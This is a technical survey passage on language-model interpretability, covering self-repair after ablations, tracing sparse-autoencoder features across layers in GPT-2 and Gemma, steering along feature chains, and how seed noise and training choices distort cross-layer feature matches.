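The restored information only partly replaced what was erased. The model uses spatial extent to estimate a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, and the score of a redshift probe at the end of the network fell from 0.918 to 0.865, about five times the drop from a control erasure. Zhang and colleagues also found that every attention head in the first block carried some information about spatial extent. The second block probably still had some of this information to work with, because erasing one direction from the average vector can leave the pattern across individual image tokens largely intact.

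*Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports similar experiments on BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. The study removed linearly readable information about parts of speech at one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost 6–13 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was in the first seven layers, and 17–46 points when it was in the remaining layers. One plausible reason for the smaller early losses is that the early stream still held the word itself, from which later layers could infer its part of speech.

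When the study masked the word in BERT's input, the pattern reversed, and early removals were harder to recover from. After a removal at layer 2, probes at later layers reached only 33–42% accuracy. *Amnesic Probing* also warns that its method removes only linear information, and that accuracy at a later layer was occasionally higher than expected after a complete removal.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) removed a direction that a probe used to detect memorised text in Pythia-70M. The probe's signal fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at the layer where the direction was removed, and partly recovered two layers later. The paper uses the word "re-derived" for this result, but a quarter of the signal had survived the removal, so later layers may have strengthened what was left instead of computing it again.

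### Self-repair

In self-repair, later parts of a model compensate when a researcher removes the output of an earlier part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original top prediction. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. After removals in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the predicted token.

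Self-repair is the gap between the loss one would expect from the removed part alone and the loss that occurs:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token, and a component's direct effect is what it adds to the logit without going through later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

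Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they removed individual attention heads from models in several families, using ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even raised the model's score for the correct token.

Some of this compensation happens without later layers rebuilding what was removed. Removing a head's output often makes the stream vector shorter, so the final layer normalisation scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also found neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed, which helps the prediction recover.

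Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism explains self-repair much more generally. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in these neurons, where 1 is the normal value and 0 means no signal. The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a nearly straight line:

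$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. The unit contributes −2 in the undisturbed model and 0 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases and does not compute the missing signal again, although the change looks like a repair of 2 units of damage. Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were negative. They chose the units for their links to words such as "true" and "false" and studied only one task in these models, so the result may not cover every kind of self-repair. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, seven of ten attention heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

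Other components may really take over a missing job. McGrath and colleagues describe this case with a simple formula. A variable $u$ normally reaches the output through one component, whose value is $x = u$, and a backup adds

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In an undisturbed pass, $x = u$ and the backup adds nothing. Even perfect self-repair of this kind therefore shows only that the model can rebuild an effect, not that it does so in normal use. To explain such backups, Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first to do it may write a signal that the task is complete. Later heads would then do the task only when an experiment has removed the first head's output.

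Most of these studies also measure effects on the next token, and several different internal variables could produce those effects. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers restore missing features as well as logits. Patrawala and colleagues come closer to an answer. When they removed one layer's contribution before the next layer could read it, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the removed contribution, most strongly in early layers. However, this experiment also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

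### Evidence from undisturbed passes

There is very little direct evidence that models compute a feature again at a later layer in normal use. No published experiment appears to have followed an SAE feature through a gap and applied all three tests: the probe, the removal and the blocked attention.

There is better evidence that information often disappears soon after a layer writes it. In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If a third layer regularly restored what the second had removed, its output should resemble the first layer's. The outputs of non-adjacent layers were mostly unrelated or positively similar, but positive similarity could equally mean that both layers were strengthening something still in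 the residual stream.

The closest match to re-derivation comes from a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Voita and colleagues sorted its token vectors into 10,000 clusters at each layer and estimated how much information a vector's cluster carried about the input token. This information decreased through most of the network and recovered in the top two layers, without any intervention. They concluded that the recovered information came from other tokens in the context.

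The clusters capture the largest differences between vectors, so they may have missed information about a token's identity that stayed in the stream all along but had little influence on the clustering. A probe for token identity in the middle layers could check this. The training task may also matter, because a masked language model is trained to predict the word at the current position, whereas GPT-2, Gemma and Llama are trained to predict the next one. When Voita and colleagues trained the same architecture to predict the next word, information about the current token fell steadily and did not recover.

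## Feature flow graphs through many layers

Researchers follow a feature across many layers by joining the matches between adjacent layers into a flow graph, with features as nodes and matches as edges. Laptev and colleagues trace single features backwards through Gemma 2 2B by comparing decoder directions. Balcells and colleagues connect all the features of GPT-2 small based on their co-activation and search the whole graph for groups of features.

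### Chaining the matches

Let $m_l(j)$ be the feature of layer $l-1$ whose decoder direction is closest to that of feature $j$ in layer $l$. Applying this rule $k$ times gives the feature's ancestor $k$ layers earlier:

$$a_k(j) = m_{l-k+1}\big(\cdots m_{l-1}(m_l(j))\big).$$

At each layer, the graph can also include the closest features in the MLP and attention outputs, which suggest where new content came from. The search then continues only from the match in the previous residual stream. The same search can run forwards.

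The rule always returns an ancestor, however poor the match, so a chain can reach layer 0 even if the feature first formed in the middle of the model. Ending the chain at a weak link can avoid this. Laptev and colleagues did so in one steering experiment, using the cut-off of 0.5 mentioned earlier. They also left out MLP and attention features with a similarity below 0.15.

When two chains meet as they run backwards, they stay joined. If each feature's parent were chosen at random, only about 16% of a layer's features would have descendants ten layers later, with an average of about six each. An early feature can therefore have many descendants without being important.

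### The ancestors of a particle-physics feature

Feature 14548 in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B responds to terms from particle physics and the Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles. The table lists some of its ancestors in the residual stream.

| Layer | Feature | Automatic description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
| 1 | 13755 | Metaphorical language and scientific terms |
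| 2 | 12939 | Numerical data from surveys and observations |
| 4 | 11935 | Particle physics |
| 5 | 14558 | Mathematical notation or scientific data |
| 6 | 2452 | Dark matter detection and experiments |
| 7 | 16335 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11 | 7614 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
| 14 | 5262 | Quarks and their properties |
| 17 | 8130 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
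| 20 | 12523 | Particle physics and the Standard Model |
| 24 | 14548 | Particle physics and Standard Model parameters |

Laptev and colleagues interpret the chain as a gradual change of theme. It begins with science and experiments, turns towards measurement at layer 7 and becomes more theoretical from layer 17. At both layers, the chain's feature has the high MLP similarity discussed earlier, so the MLP may have supplied the new content. The closest MLP features in layers 20 to 24 also tend to be more theoretical than the residual stream features they match.

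The later part of the chain is more convincing, because nearly all the descriptions from layer 7 onwards concern particle physics, while the earlier ones vary in topic. The links to the previous stream at layers 7 and 17 are also weak, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the chain from layer 24 would stop at layer 17.

The shift from measurement to theory is also uncertain, because the descriptions at layers 19 and 25 mention measurements again. Descriptions can vary even when activations barely change, as in the "panic" chain in GPT-2 small. Comparing each feature's activations on texts about experiments and texts about theory would show whether the theme really shifts.

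### How errors build up

If each link is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a chain of $n$ links is right with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.9$, this is about 35% for ten links and 8% for the 24 links from layer 24 back to layer 0. For the 24-link chain to be right 90% of the time, each link must be right 99.6% of the time.

Real links are unlikely to be equally reliable, since SAE Match found almost no pairs with the same description in Gemma's early layers. If each link were right 98% of the time between layers 24 and 10, but only half the time between layers 10 and 0, the chain would reach the right feature about 75% of the time at layer 10 and less than 0.1% of the time at layer 0. Some errors matter little, because the wrong feature may be closely related to the right one.

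SAE Match can compose its permutations in the same way. If $P^{(A\to B)}$ matches the features of layer $A$ to those of layer $B$, then

$$P^{(A\to C)} \approx P^{(B\to C)}\,P^{(A\to B)}.$$

Balagansky and colleagues predicted that this approximation would get worse with distance. Their comparison from layers 10, 12 and 20, described earlier, supported this because composed matches diverged from direct ones at all but short distances.

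Laptev and colleagues nevertheless chose composition because features change so much across many layers that direct matching becomes difficult. Either method can fail. Suppose a feature's direction rotates by 15° per layer, always in the same plane. Adjacent directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so a chain can follow the feature, but after six layers the direction is perpendicular to where it started and a direct match fails. If the direction stays fixed but an intermediate layer's dictionary has no entry for it, the chain follows the wrong feature from there, while the direct match still works. A chain is more credible where both methods lead to the same feature, since two unrelated errors would rarely lead to the same one of 16,000 features.

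Training the dictionaries together could make the links more reliable. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained the features of each layer to predict those of the next. The features $z_l$ first produce an estimate of the next layer's residual stream vector, which the next layer's encoder turns into predicted features $\hat z_{l+1}$. Training then minimises

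$$\|\hat z_{l+1} - z_{l+1}\|^2.$$

Training starts at the last layer, whose features are trained to reproduce the model's output, and proceeds backwards. In eight models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, features in adjacent layers corresponded more closely than they did with the other methods tested. Kaneko and colleagues point out that the measures of correspondence overlap with the training objective, so they rely mainly on interventions as independent evidence. Features in these dictionaries may be easier to follow across layers, but training may favor features that are easy to predict, so these dictionaries cannot show how long features last in dictionaries trained separately.

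### Communities in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues built a graph with about 300,000 nodes, one for each feature in the 12 dictionaries, and more than 6 billion possible edges. They calculated each of their four co-activation measures for every pair of features in adjacent layers and set scores below 0.1 to zero. They used the Louvain and Leiden algorithms to find groups of related features, called communities.

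Both algorithms can search for groups with a high modularity, which compares the edges inside each group with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ is the number of those edges inside group $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of its features' edge counts. The algorithms move features between groups whenever this raises $Q$, then treat each group as a single node and repeat. Leiden has an extra step that keeps every group connected.

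The simplest communities are long chains with one feature per layer, such as the "panic" chain and a chain for important moments that begins in layer 6. Others have several similar features in each layer and cover a broader topic, such as the C++ programming language or various operations. The cases of narrowing described earlier, such as "evidence" and "special", also come from communities. One community combines features for the names "Allen" and "Adams".

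The combination of the two names could be a side effect of modularity. Merging two groups with $e$ edges between them raises $Q$ whenever

$$e > \frac{K_1 K_2}{2m}.$$

A chain with one feature in each of the 12 layers has 11 edges. If a single edge connects two such chains, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are both 23, so merging them raises $Q$ in any graph with more than about 265 edges. The GPT-2 graph has far more, since the persistence rates imply at least 50,000 edges with a correlation of 0.95 or higher. One accidental link could therefore join two unrelated chains. Raising the similarity threshold would test this, because a weak link would disappear while strong chains remained.

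The communities also depend on the similarity measure, the threshold and whether edges have weights. Balcells and colleagues suggest using algorithms designed for layered graphs, for instance ones that penalise communities with many nodes in one layer. The communities are useful for finding examples to study, but their number and size are weak evidence about how GPT-2 organises information.

### Testing whether links are causal

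Two linked features may both respond to something earlier, such as the token's embedding, without either affecting the other. Balcells and colleagues checked their links by removing upstream features from the residual stream. For each measure and each pair of adjacent layers, they sampled ten pairs of features from each of ten similarity ranges, for a total of 1,100 pairs per measure. Because similarity was only weakly related to the size of the removal's effect, they advise treating the graph as mainly correlational.

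They measured effects in raw activation units, so a downstream feature with large activations could show a large effect even if it changed little proportionally. Droste and colleagues avoid this by dividing each effect by the target feature's standard deviation. Some of the weakness in GPT-2 small may therefore come from differences in scale, and some from the redundant causes mentioned earlier.

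Removing an upstream feature can have a strong effect on a downstream one even if the next layer has computed nothing. If the two features have the same direction, the removal takes away most of the downstream feature's input. This confirms that the residual stream carries the information between them.

Laptev and colleagues ran a larger test in Gemma 2 2B, using the 13,106 active features from layers 6, 12 and 18 mentioned earlier. These came from five random tokens in each of 35 texts, with up to 25 features per token at each layer. Four rules determined which parent to remove:

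- the partner in a one-to-one assignment
- the feature with the closest decoder direction
- all five of the closest features
- one of those five at random

A removal counted as successful if it switched off the target feature. The success rate included only cases with an active parent, so features "from nowhere" did not lower it. The study also measured the activation change, $1 - z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$, which is 1 when the target switches off completely.

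The closest feature did better than a random choice from the top five. For MLP and attention parents, removing all five worked about as well as removing only the closest, so the other four seem to have added little. The two rules differed mainly when a target had one active parent in the previous stream and another in the MLP or attention output. These results support using the closest direction to find causes, at least where that match is active.

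Removing one parent reduced the target's activation less when the target had several active parents. Laptev and colleagues suggest that such groups behave like circuits. The same pattern would appear if the parents' contributions simply added up, as the next table shows for a JumpReLU feature that activates only when its input exceeds 10.

| Input from the previous stream's match | Input from the MLP match | Activation before | Activation after removing the MLP match | Activation change |
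|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, the feature stays active because the other parent keeps it above its threshold. In the third row, neither parent is enough alone, so removing either one switches the feature off. The smaller average effect suggests that cases like the second row were common, but it does not show that the parents interact in any more complex way.

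Residual stream parents were the most influential, partly because they can affect the target both directly and through the next layer's attention block and MLP, which also read the stream. Removing a residual stream parent can therefore remove a second parent as well, which happened about as often as the target switched off entirely. In most cases, a target with several parents switched off only when all of them were removed.

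Even with all its known parents removed, the target feature was in many cases about as likely to stay active as to switch off. When it stayed active, it must have had other causes, such as information from other tokens or features that the matching missed. Removing an MLP feature also sometimes gave the target a new attention parent, although attention runs before the MLP in each layer of Gemma. Laptev and colleagues regard these cases as sporadic, but the cases suggest some noise in how the method identifies parents.

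A graph of pairwise links also cannot show when two features have an effect only in combination. To look for such cases, Droste and colleagues scored each set of an upstream feature $s$, an MLP feature $u$ and a target $t$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}.$$

Suppose that the target's average activation is 1 overall, 3 when $s$ is active, 2 when $u$ is active and 12 when both are, with a standard deviation of 2. If the effects added up, the average with both active would be 4 and the score would be 0. Instead, the score is $(12 - 4)/2 = 4$. Most of the strong effects in Pythia-160M involved no close match in direction, so a flow graph based on decoder directions would omit many of these combinations.

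A causal test should also check for general damage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares the change in the intended target with the average change in all other features. A ratio near 1 would mean that the removal had no specific effect. Applying this test to flow graphs would help separate the effects of a specific link from those of disturbing the residual stream.

### Steering along a chain

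Steering means adding or removing directions inside a model to change its output. To suppress scientific topics, Laptev and colleagues started with ten features from layers 3 to 24, built their flow graphs, and kept the ancestors and descendants with relevant descriptions. Gemma 2 2B then continued a sentence about the biggest problem of theoretical physics. Another language model rated the text for topic and coherence, and the total score was

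$$(1 - \text{topic score}) \times \text{coherence}.$$

Steering with features from the graph scored higher than using only the ten initial features, and was less sensitive to the strength of the intervention. Intervening on all layers up to a given one also worked better than intervening on that layer alone. At higher strengths, the best single layer to intervene on was earlier in the model. Laptev and colleagues suggest that many small changes distort the residual stream less than one large change, and that removing features early lets later layers recover general linguistic information.

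The benefits were less clear when the aim was to add a topic. Starting from four layer 12 features, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, the researchers pushed the model along similar directions in several layers. This usually made the topic stronger but could make the text less coherent. To limit the damage, one version reduced the strength with depth:

$$s_l = s\,e^{-0.05\,l}.$$

If the pushes at layers 0 to 12 share a direction and no layer erases them, they add up to almost ten times the initial strength $s$. The researchers tried several strengths for each method, which makes the comparison fairer, but the extra effect and the loss of coherence may still come partly from a larger total push.

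*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) compared a related method with several alternatives. The method links features that are active on the same inputs and have similar decoder directions, and keeps the links that occur more often on prompts with the unwanted behaviour than on contrasting prompts. It then averages the directions of the linked features at each layer and steers all the layers together. For Gemma 2 2B it used dictionaries at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, so each link apparently spans six layers.

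The table compares it with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers along the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts and needs no SAE. Higher numbers mean a larger reduction in the behaviour. A dash means no setting reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 while keeping relative perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, at or below 1.5.

| Model and behaviour | CAA, one layer | CAA, several layers | Graph-based steering |
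|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxic web text | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxic comments | – | – | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2 2B, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy | – | – | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic web text | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | – | – | 0.156 |

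CAA did better with several layers in four of the five cases where both versions worked, so part of the benefit does not depend on a graph. The graph-based method did better than multi-layer CAA in seven of eight cases and was the only method in the study with an acceptable setting in all eight. However, a method that adjusts selected attention heads achieved larger reductions in four cases but failed in three others. Each test used only 100 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance. Low perplexity is an imperfect sign of quality because repetitive text is easy to predict.

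When Saadatinia and colleagues dropped or reversed the requirement for similar directions, the text became much less fluent on the hardest behaviours. Similar directions would help even if no feature caused the next, so this result does not confirm the links. Four pushes of length 1 in the same direction add up to a push of length 4. If they are perpendicular, they add up to a push of length 2, which moves only 1 along each intended direction. The researchers describe their links as approximations of causal influence and do not claim to have established any individual one.

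A flow graph may also help explain unexpected results. Strong steering with a layer 12 feature for mentions of London can produce text about fashion and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues found that the feature's ancestors in the first half of the model concern fashion, and suggest that the London feature inherited this meaning. But if the London feature's direction overlaps with a fashion direction, strong steering would promote both topics whether or not one feature came from the other. A better test would be to use flow graphs to predict the side effects of steering with other features before trying it.

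Successful steering shows that the chosen directions can change the output as intended, but not that one feature in the chain normally produces the next, because the intervention adds all of them from outside. The features may also work well because the researchers chose ones with relevant descriptions. A more informative experiment would compare the chain with topic features chosen separately at each layer, matching the number of features, the similarity of their directions and the total steering strength. If the chain still worked better, that would be evidence that the links between its features matter.

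## How much of the pattern is dictionary training noise

Two SAEs trained on the same layer fail to match on many features if their random starting weights differ. The transformer cannot cause these failures, because both dictionaries describe the same activations. So when a feature in layer 7 has no match in layer 8, that does not by itself show that the transformer changed something between the two. To interpret a match rate between layers, we also need to know the match rate between SAEs trained on the same layer from different starting weights.

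### Retraining an SAE on the same layer

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose, compares two SAEs trained on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE has about 32,000 features. A feature counted as shared if one-to-one matching paired it with the same feature in the other SAE by both encoder row and decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each. Only 42% of the features were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

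The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of an average dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to label. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of predicting where the feature is active. Its assigned partner in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from adjacent layers, this feature would have counted as vanished.

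*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, measures seed stability for each feature separately. The study trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. Again, only the starting weights differed. For feature $i$ of one SAE, the reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 that contain a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

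The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

This average is not directly comparable with the 42% and 30% because the models, components and widths differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder rows to match. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell when a dictionary had more features or more of them active per token, and rose with longer training. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

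The type of SAE matters too. The table gives some of their results for layer 7 of GPT-2.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use ReLU, so seed noise is probably a smaller problem for them than for Llama Scope, which began as TopK. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with ReLU than with TopK, and cite earlier studies in which narrower ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. The ReLU dictionaries are more stable but explain less of the variance.

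Seed noise also varies with depth. In a separate comparison of TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Seed noise therefore can't easily explain why Balcells and colleagues found more disappearances in the later layers of GPT-2 small. In Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. That drop could contribute to the rise in persistence with depth, but it is small, and the stable share did not rise steadily over the same layers.

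### Two explanations for unstable features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. There are many good ways to divide up the activations, and each training run finds one of them. The SAE loss has many local minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches.

Experiments with known variables support the idea that a dictionary captures only some of the variables present. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 variables in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare. SAEs with 3,200 features explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types tested recovered 7–9% of the variables, almost all of them common, while TopK recovered 43%. If real dictionaries behave similarly,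 a rare variable could easily have a feature in one layer and none in the next.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, called basis ambiguity. Several variables may share a region of the activation space that has fewer dimensions than there are variables. Every SAE recovers the region, but different sets of directions within it give nearly the same loss, so each SAE learns its own set.

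One test used an artificial example with 100 variables in 32 dimensions. The directions of 80 variables were spread over the whole space, and those of the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 nearly every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This could mislead a comparison between layers. Suppose, for example, that both layers carry information in the same plane, but the first dictionary has features at 0° and 90° and the second has features at 45° and 135°. The feature at 45° has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both features of the first dictionary, which looks like a merge. The feature at 90° has the same similarity to both features of the second, which looks like a split. With a threshold of 0.75, no features match, and we would count two disappearances and two first appearances, even though the plane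 hasn't changed.

In GPT-2, unstable features have little effect individually. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Even so, the reconstruction hardly changed, and the model's predictions worsened much less than when they removed stable features. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also tend to be about spelling, and 39% of them contain the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

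Unstable features are more reproducible as a group than they are individually. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another.

But the region in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane. The effective rank of the unstable features is 59–65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length, so subspaces this large will inevitably agree to some extent. Gerasimov and colleagues present basis ambiguity as one mechanism behind unstable features and do not claim that it produces all of them.

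When a feature seems to vanish, each of the two explanations can be checked in a different way. If the next dictionary left the feature out by chance, retraining that dictionary a few times should eventually produce a match. If the next dictionary learned different directions in the same region, the old direction should be close to a combination of several new features, even if it is not close to any single one. A researcher could test this by projecting the old direction onto the span of a few related features. The group has to be small because a large enough one can reproduce any direction.

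Both explanations also make apparent splits and merges less trustworthy when they involve rare features with overlapping directions. A split would be more convincing if the same parent and children appeared together in dictionaries trained with several random seeds.

Comparing pooled dictionaries across layers could remove much of the seed noise, but it would require training several SAEs per layer. Gerasimov and colleagues built a pooled dictionary by combining the features of many SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. During tuning, some features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

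### Uneven L0, training data and poor descriptions

The uneven L0 of the dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used for the early layers of Gemma 2 2B could create the appearance of change by itself. Suppose that the model does nothing at these layers and that each active feature can have only one active partner in the next layer:

| Step | Active features before and after | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
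| Layer 2 to 3 | 141 and 59 | At least 58% seem to vanish |
| Layer 3 to 4 | 59 and 125 | At least 53% of those at layer 4 seem new |
| Layer 4 to 5 | 125 and 68 | At least 46% seem to vanish |

These limits apply to measures based on activity. SAE Match compares weights, which L0 affects less directly, for instance through splitting and absorption.

Balagansky and colleagues chose these dictionaries because Neuronpedia had descriptions for them. Evening out L0 improved results on their layer-replacement test, but that test did not use descriptions, so it doesn't show how many more pairs the language-model judge would have rated as the same with L0 evened out. Matching two Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer, one with an L0 of about 60 and the other about 140, would show how many matches fail because of the difference in sparsity alone.

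The training data also affects which features a dictionary contains, since a variable has to occur often enough in the text for the dictionary to learn a feature for it. Within one public set, every layer's SAE learns from the same kind of text, so this matters most when researchers compare different sets. Cho and colleagues compared features for the same 627 tokens in Gemma Scope and in a set of BatchTopK dictionaries trained on the same two Gemma models. Removing the BatchTopK features disturbed later layers more than removing the Gemma Scope features did. The sets differ in training text, width and other details, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

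Lieberum and colleagues note that even SAEs within one set did not always receive the same data, or receive it in the same order, because their training jobs ran at different speeds. The two seed studies kept the data and its order fixed, so their match rates reflect only the different starting weights. Those rates are probably somewhat higher than they would be for dictionaries that also saw different data.

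Poor descriptions limit any measure that relies on a language-model judge. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average description scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, and a quarter scored below 0.62. If a quarter of descriptions are too poor to use and the errors are independent, both descriptions are usable in only $0.75^2 \approx 56\%$ of pairs. A judge might then rate little more than half of the pairs as the same, even if every feature continued unchanged. The limit for Gemma could be higher or lower, because GPT-4o wrote those descriptions and two copies of a feature may receive the same wrong description. One could measure the limit by describing each feature twice, using different samples of text, and asking the judge to compare the two descriptions.

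### Starting weights that create false matches

Training choices can also make features seem more persistent than they are. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, sped up training by starting an SAE from the trained weights of a nearby layer's SAE. According to *Group-SAE* (2024), this works both forwards and backwards through the layers. An SAE that starts this way contains a copy of every feature in its neighbour, so the match rate is 100% before training begins. It then falls only as far as training on the new layer's activations changes the features. Such SAEs are poor for measuring persistence, but they offer a conservative test for change, since a feature that moves far from its starting copy does so despite a bias towards staying.

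Gemma Scope may have a milder form of the same problem. Paulo and Belrose report that DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. They think the positive results of SAE Match probably depend on this. If the seed also gave dictionaries of equal width the same starting weights, then feature 500 in layer 12 and feature 500 in layer 13 started with the same direction.

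How much this matters depends on how far features move during training. Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B and found that its directions moved little at first. After 10% of the training, it explained 82% of the variance, close to the final 86%, while many features still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to their starting directions. Suppose that two features both keep a similarity of 0.8 to the same start and otherwise move in unrelated directions. Their similarity to each other is

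$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64.$$

Two features that start training from the same point could count as persistent at the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 used in earlier studies, even if they had come to represent different things. Their similarity to each other reaches 0.3 if each keeps a similarity of only about 0.55 to that starting point.

Several results suggest that the shared seed is not the main reason why features match in Gemma Scope. If it were, matched features should have the same number. When Balagansky and colleagues paired features by number, without any search, the squared error was high. In the particle-physics chain that Laptev and colleagues traced, the matched features have different numbers, such as 2452 in layer 6 and 16335 in layer 7. Despite the shared seed, 83% of layer 0 features also had no match in layer 1 by Cho and colleagues' loose rule.

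These results do not rule out a smaller effect in later layers, where Cho and colleagues found matches for over 95% of features. Counting the matched pairs whose two features have the same number would test for this. If the numbering were arbitrary, a one-to-one matching of 16,384 features would contain about one such pair, so a count in the hundreds would show that the seed influenced the matching.

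### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Another way to check what a method detects is to apply it to a transformer that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, and had a language model describe 100 features from each.

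The descriptions were often about as accurate for the randomised models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. Accuracy was near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding. A likely reason is that even a random transformer keeps the token's identity in the residual stream, where an SAE can find interpretable features for it.

The features of trained and randomised models did differ in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In randomised models it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way.

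Token features can produce persistence that has little to do with learned computation. The long "panic" chain in GPT-2 small shows that the word stays readable from layer to layer, but something similar might happen in a network with random weights. The persistence is still real, because the information remains in the residual stream. To see how much persistence goes beyond token identity, researchers could match features between the layers of a randomised transformer and compare the match rates with those of the trained model, or count single-token features separately.

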